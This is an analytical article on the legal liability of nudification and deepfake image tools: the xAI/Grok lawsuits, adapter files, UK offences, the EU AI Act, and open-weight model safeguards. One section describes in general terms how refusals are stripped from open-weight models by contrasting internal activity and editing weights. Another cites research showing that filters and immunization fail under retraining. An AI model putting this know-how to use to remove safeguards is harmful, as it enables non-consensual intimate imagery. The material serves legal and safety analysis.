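California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January and sent the company a cease-and-desist letter two days later. Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November, naming SpaceX, which now owns xAI, as a defendant. Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about Grok's safeguards. Their marketing evidence is statements that the product was safe, rather than the usual advertisements for abuse. This theory would be harder to use against a provider that had made no such statements.

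Oregon makes a further claim that does not have this weakness. It argues that offering Grok without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice, whatever the companies had said. Popular AI puts the maximum penalty for each wilful violation at $2,500 in Virginia and $25,000 in Oregon. If a court counted 1,000 violations, Virginia could collect up to $2.5 million and Oregon up to $25 million. For a company of SpaceX's size, a court order to change the product would probably matter more than these penalties.

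xAI replies that its rules prohibit such images, that "bad actors" deliberately got round its safeguards and that it promptly tightened them. In July it had acted on this position by suing a South Carolina man it accused of using Grok to make CSAM, according to *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026). He may well be liable, but that would not settle the claims against xAI.

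xAI sued in July to block Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, as Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) reports. A judge ruled against the company in September, which Techdirt attributes to the company waiting almost three months to sue. An appeals court has since put the law on hold.

Private claimants have also sued over the images. Three teenagers in Tennessee brought one case, and Harrison Dupré reports that abusers had used one girl's yearbook and homecoming photographs. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge in California let a group of women keep their names secret because their fear of retaliation was reasonable. Without such orders, many victims would have to choose between suing and staying anonymous.

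Some claimants are adults who say Grok used photographs of them as children. In September, a woman filed a suit alleging that Grok generated new illegal images from photographs of her abuse (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Musk has denied knowing of any naked images of minors that Grok produced. In November, several more people sued over naked images that they say Grok made from their childhood photographs (Hutchinson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok AI faces legal challenges over nudification*).

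The table matches the main proceedings to the five legal tests.

| Proceeding | Closest test | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, Online Safety Act | Missing safeguards | Narrowed in October; no provisional finding |
| European Commission, DSA | Missing safeguards | Undecided in early December |
| Irish and UK data protection inquiries | None directly; they concern the lawful use of photographs | Opened in February |
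| Canadian privacy commissioner | None directly; consent and appropriate purpose | Violation found in June; no power to fine |
| Virginia | Marketing evidence, in the form of safety claims | Filed in November |
| Oregon | Marketing evidence and missing safeguards | Filed in November |
| Proposed class action in California | Design defect | Judge declined in September to pause it |

None of these cases depends on showing that Grok's main purpose was to undress people. The lawyers evidently thought this would be too hard to prove because Grok also answers questions and writes code.

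### What happened to the market

Published traffic figures show no sign that the early cases shrank the market. Graphika, a company that studies online networks, counted 24 million unique visitors to 34 providers of sexual deepfakes in September 2023. The publication Indicator found an average of 18.5 million monthly visitors to 85 nudify sites in the first half of 2025. ISD later counted about 40 million for 181 sites. The three studies used different lists of sites, and a longer list usually produces a higher total, so these counts cannot establish a growth rate.

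Indicator also estimated that 18 of the sites it studied had earned between $2.6 million and $18.4 million in six months. At that rate, the average site would earn roughly $290,000 to $2 million a year. Briver's $100,000 penalty equals about four months of income at the lower figure and less than three weeks at the higher one. An operator who expected to pay that once, after years of operating, could treat it as a business expense.

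In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, found 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in images. Together the apps had 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. Many were general face-swap and image apps, so these totals overstate the demand for undressing. Apple removed 28 of the apps after the report.

ISD's searches of both app stores found no nudify apps. A month later, in July, San Francisco's City Attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 such apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). Apple then removed several, *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026) reports. This supports ISD's warning that keyword searches miss some of these apps.

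### The audit of Members of the European Parliament

*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), an October 2026 brief from the German policy institute Agora Digital Transformation, measured how much of this material can still be found for Members of the European Parliament (MEPs). Between 26 and 30 September, the researchers searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography, leaked celebrity pictures or covert photographs of women. They used ten custom Google search engines, each covering 20 sites, and sorted the results into five categories. They did not download any images or contact any sellers.

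They found results for 50 MEPs, of whom 46 were women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament. An MEP could fall into several categories:

| What the search found | MEPs |
|---|---|
| Manipulated sexual images, still online | 8 |
| A "gateway" page linking a nudify tool beside the MEP's portrait or biography | 22 |
| A page, raw material or forum request under the MEP's name | 11 |
| A search result whose content was gone or may never have existed | 37 |
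| A search result for a site that authorities had closed | 26 |

The headline figure of 50 may be too high, because the researchers confirmed live manipulated images of only eight MEPs, all of them women. Some site owners may have listed politicians' names just to attract searches. But the method could find only what Google had indexed on those 200 sites, so it would miss images in private chats or on other websites.

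The gateway pages are the most relevant finding for a ban on tools. Their owners offer a named woman as a target and link to another site where the visitor can make the picture. An owner who only publishes the link does not provide an AI system and might not use one either, so the EU ban does not seem to cover the page. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to gateway sites. The English offence might already cover some of them because it applies to a thing that facilitates making intimate images, but a court would have to accept that a page of links does so.

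The audit also found that search results can outlast a site's closure. Authorities seized the domain of CFAKE, one of the sites, in June 2026. Nearly four months later, Google still returned results from it for ten MEPs. The images were no longer available on the site, but a stranger searching for one of these women could still learn that someone had made or advertised such images of her.

### App stores, search engines and payment companies

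An operator can hide behind a foreign company, but it still needs customers to find its site and pay for images. So on the day the EU ban took effect, the European Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It asked whether they had assessed the risk of fuelling gender-based violence and how they stopped users, including minors, from downloading illegal apps. The Commission made the requests under the DSA, so it does not have to find the maker of any app. At this stage it is only asking for information, and a poor answer would not by itself establish that a company broke the law.

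Payment companies were not among the recipients, and the DSA's duties for very large platforms do not cover them. In the United States, 47 attorneys general wrote to payment companies and search engines in August 2025, urging them to stop serving sellers of this material. Shultz and colleagues propose a legal duty for payment providers, app stores, hosts and domain registrars to check whom they serve.

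California has gone further with AB 621, in force since January 2026. The law lets victims and public prosecutors sue a business that knowingly helps a deepfake pornography service operate. If a business receives evidence that it is serving one and does not stop within 30 days, the law presumes that it knew. A bank or web host therefore doesn't have to investigate every customer, but it risks being sued if it ignores well-documented evidence about one. Prosecutors can seek up to $25,000 for each violation, or $50,000 if the business acted with malice.

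This arrangement works well for System A, the undressing website, because its home page usually contains all the evidence needed for a letter. It is less suitable for System C, the general photo editor. A payment company that cut off the editor after a single complaint would punish thousands of customers who use it for ordinary edits, and the company is poorly placed to judge whether the editor's filter is adequate.

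### What offshore operators escape

A teenager in New Jersey sued the operator of ClothOff, a well-known nudify service, in October 2025. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers, who believed that its owners lived in Belarus, had trouble even delivering the court papers. The same month, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, but such an order has little effect on owners with no staff or money in the country.

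Regulators with more resources have similar problems. Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, told a parliamentary committee in a letter, *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), that recovering fines from overseas sites with no British assets is "particularly challenging". He also explained that Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies, advertisers or internet providers cut off a site, but only while the site is still breaking the law. An operator can therefore block British visitors when Ofcom approaches, leave its fine unpaid and later reopen. Griffiths asked for Ofcom to have the power to seek orders in advance or over an unpaid fine alone, and clear authority to extend an order to copies of a site without returning to court.

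Enforcement seems to deter companies that have something to lose in the country concerned. xAI restricted Grok two days after Ofcom opened its case and before any regulator had ruled, and the British company that eSafety warned left Australia without being fined. This evidence gives much less reason to expect an anonymous operator abroad to stop. Such an operator probably has more to fear from losing its place in search results or its ability to take card payments than from a €35 million fine that nobody can collect.

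## Fine-tuned models and adapter files

Large, well-known websites have hosted many of the files that turn a general model into an abusive one, so a regulator may have someone to act against even when an anonymous operator offshore is beyond its reach. Making such a file is a separate act from training the general model. The developer of System D, the open-weight general model, trained it on a vast mixed collection of pictures so that people could use it for many things. The maker of System E, the adapter for sexual images of one real person, picks a woman, gathers photographs of her and runs the training, usually without the developer's knowledge. A court can judge the making of E by its own purpose, even though E cannot work without D.

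Legislators have long accounted for this. The Budapest Convention covers programs designed or adapted for computer crime, and both English tool offences of 2026 cover adapting a thing as well as making it. The person responsible for the adaptation is usually someone new, but it can be the original developer. If D's developer released its own undressing version, it would be answerable for a second product with a different purpose.

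### The Oxford study of likeness models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute measured how common files like E had become by the end of 2024. They first collected the 34,439 model variants on Civitai that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity", four fifths of which were LoRAs. They then took 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux from Civitai and Hugging Face, another large model-sharing site, leaving out those that few people had downloaded. They judged from each variant's name and description whether it was meant to depict an identifiable person. About 2,080 were, and 96% of these depicted women.

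Some of the people depicted were not famous. More than 1,000 of the "Celebrity" models had an Instagram tag, and one depicted a woman with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The first such model appeared on Civitai in November 2022, the month the site opened, and uploaders added almost 2,400 in December 2024. By then, about 44% of new Flux adapters on the site depicted a real person.

A few accounts uploaded a large share of these models. Of the 2,804 users who uploaded at least one, about half uploaded only one, while one user uploaded 975. Few can have done it for the money, at least on Civitai, where tips for all the models together came to roughly $1,500. A legal test based on advertising budgets or subscription income would apply to almost none of these uploads.

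The study counted files without running them, because the researchers did not want to create deepfakes themselves. The count therefore does not show how many of the models produce convincing sexual images. It could overstate the harm, since a likeness model can also be used for harmless images, such as a film star on a birthday card. It could also understate the harm, because it excludes files that people share privately.

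### What an adapter reveals about its purpose

The upload page is the easiest evidence to collect, but it often understates the model's purpose. Only about one in eight of the 2,080 likeness models also had names suggesting sexual content, and most of those depicted performers in adult films. Some uploaders were more open in their descriptions. One wrote that a model of an adult performer was "trained by nsfw dataset" ("not safe for work", meaning sexual material), which comes close to admitting that the model was designed for sexual content. Others asked users not to make sexual images but did nothing to prevent it, and a court could treat that request much as American courts have treated "for research only" labels.

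Sample images are good evidence of a file's purpose only when they are explicit. At the time of the study, Civitai prohibited sexual pictures of real people on its pages, so an uploader had to choose clean samples whatever the file was for.

The training pictures are stronger evidence. If the maker of E trained it on pornography with the woman's face pasted in, an innocent explanation is hard to imagine. Makers seldom publish their training pictures, but police can look for them on a seized computer. Some popular training programs write the names of the image folders and a count of the caption words into the adapter file, unless the maker strips them out. An investigator can also run the file with a neutral instruction, such as a request for a woman in a garden, and see whether the output shows her naked.

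None of this works well if the purpose is split between two files. A user can load several adapters at once, in which case the model computes with

W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

where the first pair of tables might hold a colleague's face and the second a general knack for nudity. Somebody could train the first on 20 clothed holiday photographs and somebody else could make the second for imaginary people. Neither file shows a purpose of making sexual images of that colleague. The evidence would have to come from whatever joins them, for example a description that recommends the second file, or saved settings that load both. The person who combines them has arguably adapted a thing for the harmful use, even if both makers are blameless.

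### Section 46A and CSAM image-generators

The strictest British offence is in section 46A, which the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds to the Sexual Offences Act 2003. It is a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for producing CSAM or "facilitating" its production. "Thing" includes a program, a service and information in electronic form, so it covers an adapter, which is only a table of numbers. The word "facilitating" matters because an adapter cannot produce a picture without its base model.

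The Home Office's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that ministers wanted to change the law because child sexual abuse images were already illegal, but the models that offenders had fine-tuned to make them were not. Offenders train ordinary models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child, and some sell the results. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material, found a web page with links to models of 128 named victims. Under the older law, someone who downloaded one of those models committed no image offence until they made a picture.

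The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and a sentence of 12 months or more brings the notification rules for sex offenders. The accused has a defence in these situations:

- someone sent him the generator unasked, and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time (for possession only);
- he did not know, and had no cause to suspect, what the thing was (for possession, supply or an offer to supply);
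- he acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime, or for criminal proceedings;
- he acted for the intelligence services or for Ofcom's online safety work.

A person accused of making or adapting a generator cannot use either of the first two defences. That seems fair, since the prosecution must already show that he made or adapted it for that use.

According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The statute contains no such assurance, but its wording has much the same effect for D, because nobody made or adapted D for creating abuse images. A man who downloads D intending to make CSAM does not possess a generator either, at least until he adapts it. Somebody who fine-tunes a model on a mixed collection that includes abuse images is less clearly protected. Parliament did not write "primarily" or "solely", so a harmful use alongside several harmless ones may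 be enough to make the model a generator.

On 25 August the official text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* still marked the offence, in section 46A and its counterparts for Scotland and Northern Ireland, as not in force. Most of the Act takes effect only on dates that ministers appoint by regulations. According to the law firm DWF's briefing on the Act, the first regulations brought in the provisions on adult intimate images on 29 June. Anyone relying on the offence for conduct after 25 August needs to check whether ministers have since appointed a date.

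### Why the adult offence is narrower

The part of the Act titled *Purported intimate image generators* creates section 66I, the offence for adult intimate images, and does not list possession among the punishable acts. Section 66I also has the reasonable-steps defence, which section 46A lacks. The offences differ because adults can consent to sexual images of themselves. A tool for making such images may therefore have a lawful use and a careful supplier, whereas no safeguard could make a CSAM generator acceptable.

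Leaving out possession has an odd result for E. A man who trains the adapter at home from 20 photographs of a colleague has made a generator, so he may have committed the offence before he produces any pictures. A friend who downloads the finished file has not committed it, although both men have the same file and may have the same plans. The friend breaks the law only when he uses the file to create an image, which is a separate offence in England. Extending section 66I to possession would remove this difference, but it would also criminalise people who downloaded a large bundle of adapters without knowing what each one did.

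The Home Office's guidance for police on section 66I and the sections that go with it, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026), offers some help with these distinctions. It is non-statutory, so it does not change what a court may decide.

### When a host is liable

Both offences have exemptions for websites that store other people's files. Under the CSAM provisions, an internet service does not commit the offence by storing a file for a user outside its authority or control if it did not know what the file was when the user provided it. Once it finds out, it must promptly remove the file or disable access to it. The exemption in section 66I also depends on knowledge and prompt removal.

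The exemption is more lenient to hosts than the general defence is to individuals. A private person who had cause to suspect that a file was a CSAM generator loses the defence, while a host with the same cause keeps the exemption until it knows. This leniency is practical, because a site with hundreds of thousands of files cannot investigate each one. But it also discourages sites from checking, because a host that examines every upload will find more generators than one that waits for complaints, and it has to act on each one it finds.

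The exemption covers only storage. Some model-sharing sites also let visitors generate images by running an adapter on the site's own computers. A site that does this is offering an image-generation service and would have trouble claiming that it only stores files. It might also lose protection for uploads it commissioned, because the uploader could then be acting under its authority.

Removing files on notice is slow for a collection as large as the one Hawkins and colleagues found. Each woman has to discover the file, report it and hope that nobody uploads it again. Suspending accounts is quicker. Civitai could have taken down 975 of the 34,439 models, nearly 3%, by removing a single account.

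### What the hosting sites changed

At the time of the study, the two sites had different rules, and neither set worked well. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the explicit consent of the people in it, yet the researchers found almost 200 likeness models there, none with any reference to consent. Civitai's rules dealt with the displayed images, so an uploader who kept the samples decent could offer a model of a real woman without strictly breaking the rules.

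Civitai enforced its rules on children much better. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of a child. With the same staff and software, Civitai had let through tens of thousands of models of adults, which suggests that the difference lay mainly in what it chose to prohibit.

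In May 2025, the month the study appeared, Civitai banned all models and images of real people. Payment companies were putting pressure on it at the time, so the study probably had little to do with the ban. Many of the files moved to other sites. In July, the news site 404 Media reported that users had uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, whose written rules had been the stricter of the two. The Oxford count of almost 200 covered only the more popular Stable Diffusion and Flux variants, so the difference between the two figures does not measure growth, but both show how little a written rule achieves without enforcement.

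### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

Under the EU AI Act, a person who adapts someone else's model can become a provider in two ways, depending on whether the result is a system or a model.

The operator of A, the undressing website, offers a system under its own name. This makes it a provider even if A runs on D's unmodified weights, so the new prohibition applies to it directly. Article 25, which covers later businesses that take over a provider's duties, is not needed here because it concerns high-risk systems, and an undressing tool is a prohibited one.

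The Act's prohibition is harder to apply to E. It covers systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system only when somebody adds further parts, such as an interface. An adapter is less than a complete model. The person who uploads E as a bare file therefore has a good argument that the ban does not cover the upload, even if its purpose is plain. If the hosting site lets visitors run E in a browser, there is a system, but its provider is more likely to be the site than the uploader. English law does not have this difficulty, because it treats an electronic file as a "thing".

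The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models do not fill the gap. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of a fixed amount, which is 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model.

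An adapter comes nowhere near this. Suppose a graphics card performs 200 trillion operations a second and trains E in 15 minutes. It performs

2 × 10¹⁴ × 900 = 1.8 × 10¹⁷ operations

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 185,000 times what E needs. The card would have to run for more than five years to reach the threshold. Lowering the fraction would not help much, because even a thousandth of 10²³ is more than 500 times the amount E needs. People can also merge two existing models by averaging their weights, which takes no training.

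The threshold is sensible for its own purpose, because it spares small companies from writing technical documentation and a summary of training data whenever they adjust a model. A company that uses a third as much computing power as the original training has probably built something substantially new. But the threshold can't serve as a test of purpose, because computing power measures how much work went into a change, not what the change was for. Training on twenty photographs of one woman is enough to change what a model is for. Crossing the threshold also wouldn't make E unlawful, since the duties that follow mostly concern documentation and copyright.

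### A model for lawful adult images

Suppose a hobbyist fine-tunes D on pictures of consenting adult performers so that it draws imaginary people having sex. The hobbyist names nobody and shows only invented faces. A user then takes a photograph of a colleague, marks her clothes and lets the model fill the gap. The model does this better than D because its extra training included pictures of naked bodies.

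Hawkins and colleagues counted 619 Stable Diffusion and Flux variants whose names advertised sexual content, and well over half did not name a real person. On Hugging Face, the sexual variants were downloaded about 700,000 times a month. A rule that banned them all because they can be used to depict real people would prohibit much lawful use.

The EU rule works reasonably well if the hobbyist offers the model through a website. Undressing a real person is a foreseeable result, so the site needs adequate safeguards. It can refuse uploaded photographs, names of real people and users' own adapters, since a service that generates images of imaginary people needs none of them. If the hobbyist insisted on accepting photographs, there would be reason to doubt the site's stated purpose.

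The hobbyist has far fewer options if he releases the model as a downloadable file. He can keep real names out of the captions and check that the performers' own faces do not reappear, but he cannot stop anybody from editing a photograph at home. In England, a prosecutor might argue that keeping the model on a server would have been a reasonable step. That argument should matter only if the court has first decided that he supplied the file for making intimate images of real people, and on these facts the court probably would not decide that. It would decide differently if he had posted instructions for editing holiday photographs or recommended a set of face adapters to go with the file.

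### A version with the refusals removed

Suppose a developer trains an image editor to refuse requests to undress people, then releases the weights. Someone publishes a version that no longer refuses anything, with a one-line description calling it "uncensored". One common method of removing refusals needs no further training. The modifier gives the model requests it refuses and requests it accepts, compares its internal activity in the two cases, and edits the weights to suppress the pattern associated with refusing. This takes very little computing power, so the Commission's threshold is again irrelevant.

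People can have legitimate reasons to remove a model's refusals. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a medical illustration or a life drawing, and researchers want to know how easily the training can be undone. Removing every refusal at once is also weak evidence that the modifier intended any particular harm that the refusals prevented. But it is stronger evidence than the missing filter in System C, the general editor without safeguards, because removing a safeguard is a deliberate act and C's provider may never have thought about a filter.

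The requests the modifier used should often settle what the model was adapted for. A broad list covering weapons, drugs, swearing and nudity supports the claim of a general purpose. A list of demands to undress named women would show that he adapted the model for that use, and under section 66I that could outweigh a bland description of the model. If the requests concerned children, the same reasoning would apply under section 46A once it is in force, and anyone who kept a copy of the model knowing what it was would also commit an offence.

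Without such evidence, the person who publishes the file probably escapes both the English offence and the EU ban. The EU ban does apply to someone who uses the same file to run a public website, because the result is a system like C, with a foreseeable harmful output and nothing to prevent it.

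## Open-weight general models

The developer of System D, the open-weight general model, has released the weights, which lets others publish a version of the image editor with its refusals removed. The developer has therefore given up most of the tools that let the provider of System B, the general editor with tested safeguards, comply with the law. D's developer has to settle almost everything before the first download because it can't change a filter overnight, as B's provider can.

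### What the developer gives up

People who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave out its filters. Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion in August 2022 with a licence, a user agreement and a classifier meant to block sexual images. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues conclude in *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) that these measures did not substantially hinder misuse, because users could disable the classifier and the company could not in practice enforce its terms.

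People can remove trained refusals on purpose, but they can also weaken them by accident. *TamperBench* (2026), a set of tests for language models, notes that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, and that developers often test safety only on the original version. If image models behave the same way, a furniture shop that adapts D to its own catalogue could weaken D's safeguards without meaning to.

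The developer also cannot recall copies. B's provider can switch the editor off if it discovers a serious fault. D's developer can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it and pass it on.

### Duties before and after release

Some measures are possible only before release, while others need continuing control.

| Measure | When the developer acts | What is left once people have downloaded D |
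|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Before training | A gap in the model's abilities, until further training fills it |
| Refusal training | Before release | Refusals that somebody can undo |
| Testing, including after adaptation | Before release | A record of what the developer knew |
| Choosing how to release | Before release | A decision the developer can't reverse |
| Licence terms | At release | A legal claim against users it can identify |
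| Prompt and output filters | At release and afterwards | A filter that works only if the user keeps it |
| Abuse detection and account suspension | Continuously | Nothing |
| Correcting reported failures | Continuously | A new version that users may ignore |

Recital 12 of the EU's 2026 Regulation lists both kinds of measure among its examples, but makes two allowances for providers with less control. It suggests tracking and reporting misuse only for providers "retaining effective control" over a system, for instance through a web interface. It also says corrective measures must be reasonable given the system's "release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)".

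The second allowance covers only the correction of reported failures. Preventive measures must still "demonstrably" prevent the output or make it less likely. A developer could reply that these measures need only be "reasonable for the specific AI system", a standard that might take into account how people obtain the system. But if that lowered the standard for prevention too, a developer could reduce all its duties just by publishing the weights. It seems more sensible to expect greater care before release from a developer who cannot correct mistakes afterwards.

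A developer can take that care by staging the release. It first offers the model through its own website, watches how people misuse it, and only then decides whether to publish the weights. It can also test what the model does after someone adapts it. Such tests are rare even for language models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it before release against deliberately harmful fine-tuning.

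Developers of video models report even less. Kamachee and colleagues looked for five kinds of precaution in the technical reports of ten popular open-weight video generators, and wrote to all ten developers. Only two developers mentioned removing sexual material from the training data, and two mentioned testing for sexual output. The developer of CogVideoX was one of the two in each case, but it mentioned the measures only in a short email, without details. None described a staged release or tests after fine-tuning. Five had licences that prohibited non-consensual intimate images. Some developers may have done more than they reported, particularly as the researchers read only English-language reports, but a regulator would have little evidence of it.

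A licence is more useful against users the developer can identify and locate. D's developer could sue a traceable company that built an undressing website on D, but it could do very little about an anonymous user with a copy on a laptop.

### The LAION-5B finding

The developers of the first widely used open image models took little care over their training data. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 1.x on LAION-5B, a public collection of more than five billion captioned web images introduced in March 2022. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that the collection included child sexual abuse material.

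The researchers used hashing, which reduces each file to a short code that a computer can compare with the codes of known abuse images. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* refers to "hundreds of known images". SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) reported more than 1,000 and noted that the team had checked only part of the collection, so the true number was probably higher.

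The Observatory urged anyone who had built a training set from LAION-5B to delete it or have it cleaned, according to Fortune (2023). Thiel also suggested that legitimate platforms stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion for download. LAION, the group behind the collection, released a cleaned version in August 2024, about eight months later. The release did not change the models that developers had already trained on the original, and Kamachee and colleagues say people still commonly use them.

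Removing the illegal images was right, because each copy harms the child again, but it would not have stopped the models from producing CSAM. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) explains that a model trained on ordinary pictures of children and on adult sexual images may be able to combine the two. Child-safety groups therefore recommend removing pictures of children from any training dataset that contains adult sexual content. Companies including OpenAI, Meta and Google have pledged to follow the groups' recommendations.

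### Do early measures last?

Stability AI's releases allow a rough comparison. The company filtered adult content out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, which it released in November 2022. The technical report for SDXL, released in July 2023, does not describe how the company treated such content. Kamachee and colleagues counted what people had made with each generation on Civitai.

| Model | Variants tagged as sexual | Sexual variants per 100 others | Image results for three sexual search terms |
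|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 49 | More than 179,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x (filtered) | 186 | 20 | 128 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 69 | More than 300,000 |

The drop from 37,075 variants to 186 overstates what the filter achieved, because few people adapted the 2.x models for any purpose. The ratios imply about 930 non-sexual variants of 2.x, compared with roughly 76,000 of 1.x. Relative to non-sexual variants, sexual ones fell by about 60%. The researchers call this an association and accept that changes in the model's architecture or in users' tastes may have contributed. Forum posts suggest that the filter was one reason people disliked version 2.0. But those people could keep using the older version, so the filter may have moved much of the abuse to another model without preventing it.

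Creţu and colleagues tested filtering by training image models from scratch on two collections, of 2.3 million and 34 million pictures, with and without an automatic filter that removed pictures of children. For legal and ethical reasons, they measured whether the models could draw a child wearing glasses, a harmless stand-in that also requires a model to combine two ideas. They compared more than 20 ways of detecting children. The best method found 94% of the pictures of children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children.

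The filter made the stand-in only slightly harder to produce. Users needed at most 12 prompts for a 95% chance of success. Further training removed nearly all of that benefit. One filtered model then needed one more prompt than its unfiltered counterpart, and the other needed no more. To imitate a perfect filter, the researchers chose a Pokémon character that first appeared after an existing model had been trained. After further training, 87 of 100 pictures showed the character wearing glasses. The researchers conclude that filtering offers "no protection to open-weight models".

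That conclusion is fair for someone willing to retrain a model, but the experiment did not measure how many people would do so. The researchers also acknowledge that the stand-in is simpler than the real material. Filtering had side effects: both filtered models drew mothers as older women, and one had more trouble drawing playgrounds.

Another approach is to alter the finished weights so that they resist retraining. *GIFT* (Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 by trying to retrain the altered model on sexual images. In tests of up to 2,500 training steps, the model produced noise or failed pictures when asked for such images, but it could still learn harmless subjects. The experiment used only 40 explicit images, divided between the defence and the attack. The method covers one concept at a time, and its inventors say it does not guarantee full immunity.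 *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined four other such methods, mostly on image models, and found that the protection often failed under conditions the defender had not prepared for. A developer who relied on such a method alone would have trouble showing that it "demonstrably" works.

The most encouraging result comes from text models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing biology documents that might help someone make a weapon. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) about the missing subject, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and one version of their filter used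 less than 1% of the computing power that training did. But the models could still use dangerous information if a user put it in the prompt.

This result may not carry over to images. Dangerous biology consists of many separate facts, and a model trained without them has to learn each one. But a model can learn much of what a naked body looks like from images of swimwear, sculpture and sport. Someone who edits a photograph also supplies the face, the pose and the lighting, which resembles the case where O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering did not help. Even for text, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that thousands of steps of retraining may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Once one person has retrained a model, everyone else can download it.

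### What a leaky safeguard is worth

A measure that some people avoid can still be worth its cost. The filter in the earlier design-defect calculation cost €4 million a year, prevented 116,400 abusive images and paid for itself at about €34 of harm an image. Suppose a safeguard in D has the same cost, but 80% of abusers use a copy without it. It then prevents

0.20 × 116,400 = 23,280 images a year

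and the threshold rises to

€4,000,000 ÷ 23,280 ≈ €172 an image.

That figure is still low. The safeguard would be worthwhile if one victim in 200 suffered €35,000 of harm and the others suffered none. But if 99% of abusers used an unprotected copy, the safeguard would prevent only 1,164 images and the threshold would be about €3,436.

The result depends heavily on a percentage that nobody has measured, and also on who the abusers are. Kamachee and colleagues argue that extra effort should deter many of them because they are often teenagers with little technical skill. But if someone publishes an unprotected copy that is just as easy to use, abusers need no extra effort. A developer also pays for a data filter only once, while the model may stay in use for years.

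### "Without requiring significant technical modification"

Article 5(1a) of the AI Act applies to a system with a lawful purpose only if the prohibited output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification". If D, as downloaded, undresses people on request, its developer cannot rely on that phrase. The dispute is about a version of D that can't or won't do this until someone loads an adapter or obtains an altered copy.

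D's developer would say that a modification is significant if it gives the model an ability it lacked, even if the file that adds it is small. The article refers to the system's own design, training, architecture, capabilities and functions, and an adapter made by someone else is none of these. If adapters did not count as significant modifications, a regulator could judge every open image model by the most harmful adapter anyone had made for it.

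A regulator would argue that loading a ready-made adapter takes the user little time or skill, so it is hardly a significant technical task. Providers must also allow for foreseeable ways around their safeguards, and every developer of an open image model knows that people make adapters. The Commission's computing-power threshold for modifiers would also support the regulator's case, but only as a weak analogy, because it serves a different purpose.

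A similar question arises in American firearms law about unfinished guns. Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), manufacturers and gun owners challenged a federal rule that applied this definition to kits of parts. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge seven to two. In the majority opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch described how a person who had never seen the "Buy Build Shoot" kit used it to make a working gun in 21 minutes, with common tools and online videos. He accepted that other kits might need so much work that the Act would not cover them.

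The rule defines "readily" by factors such as the time, skill, equipment and expense involved. An EU regulator could apply the same factors to D, and by most of them loading an adapter would look very easy. But the comparison fails in three ways.

- A gun kit has one obvious use. D is already a finished product, and most people who use it never convert it into anything harmful.
- Every buyer has to assemble their own kit, whereas one person can adapt a model and thousands can download the result. If the test counted only the last user's effort, nearly every open model would eventually fail it.
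- A kit that counts as a firearm can still be sold, subject to rules on licensed dealers, serial numbers and background checks. A system that fails the EU test can't lawfully be released at all, which is a reason for a higher threshold.

It is probably better to judge safeguards that a user can leave out by effort, and abilities that have to be added by effect. A version of D protected only by a detachable filter would then fail, because running the weights without the filter doesn't modify the model. A version that had never learned to draw naked bodies would pass, even if adapters that add the ability existed. Trained refusals are harder to classify, because undoing them takes some technical work but adds no new ability. Neither the article nor the recital settles the point, so the Commission's final guidelines should address it.

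### Is a bare model an "AI system"?

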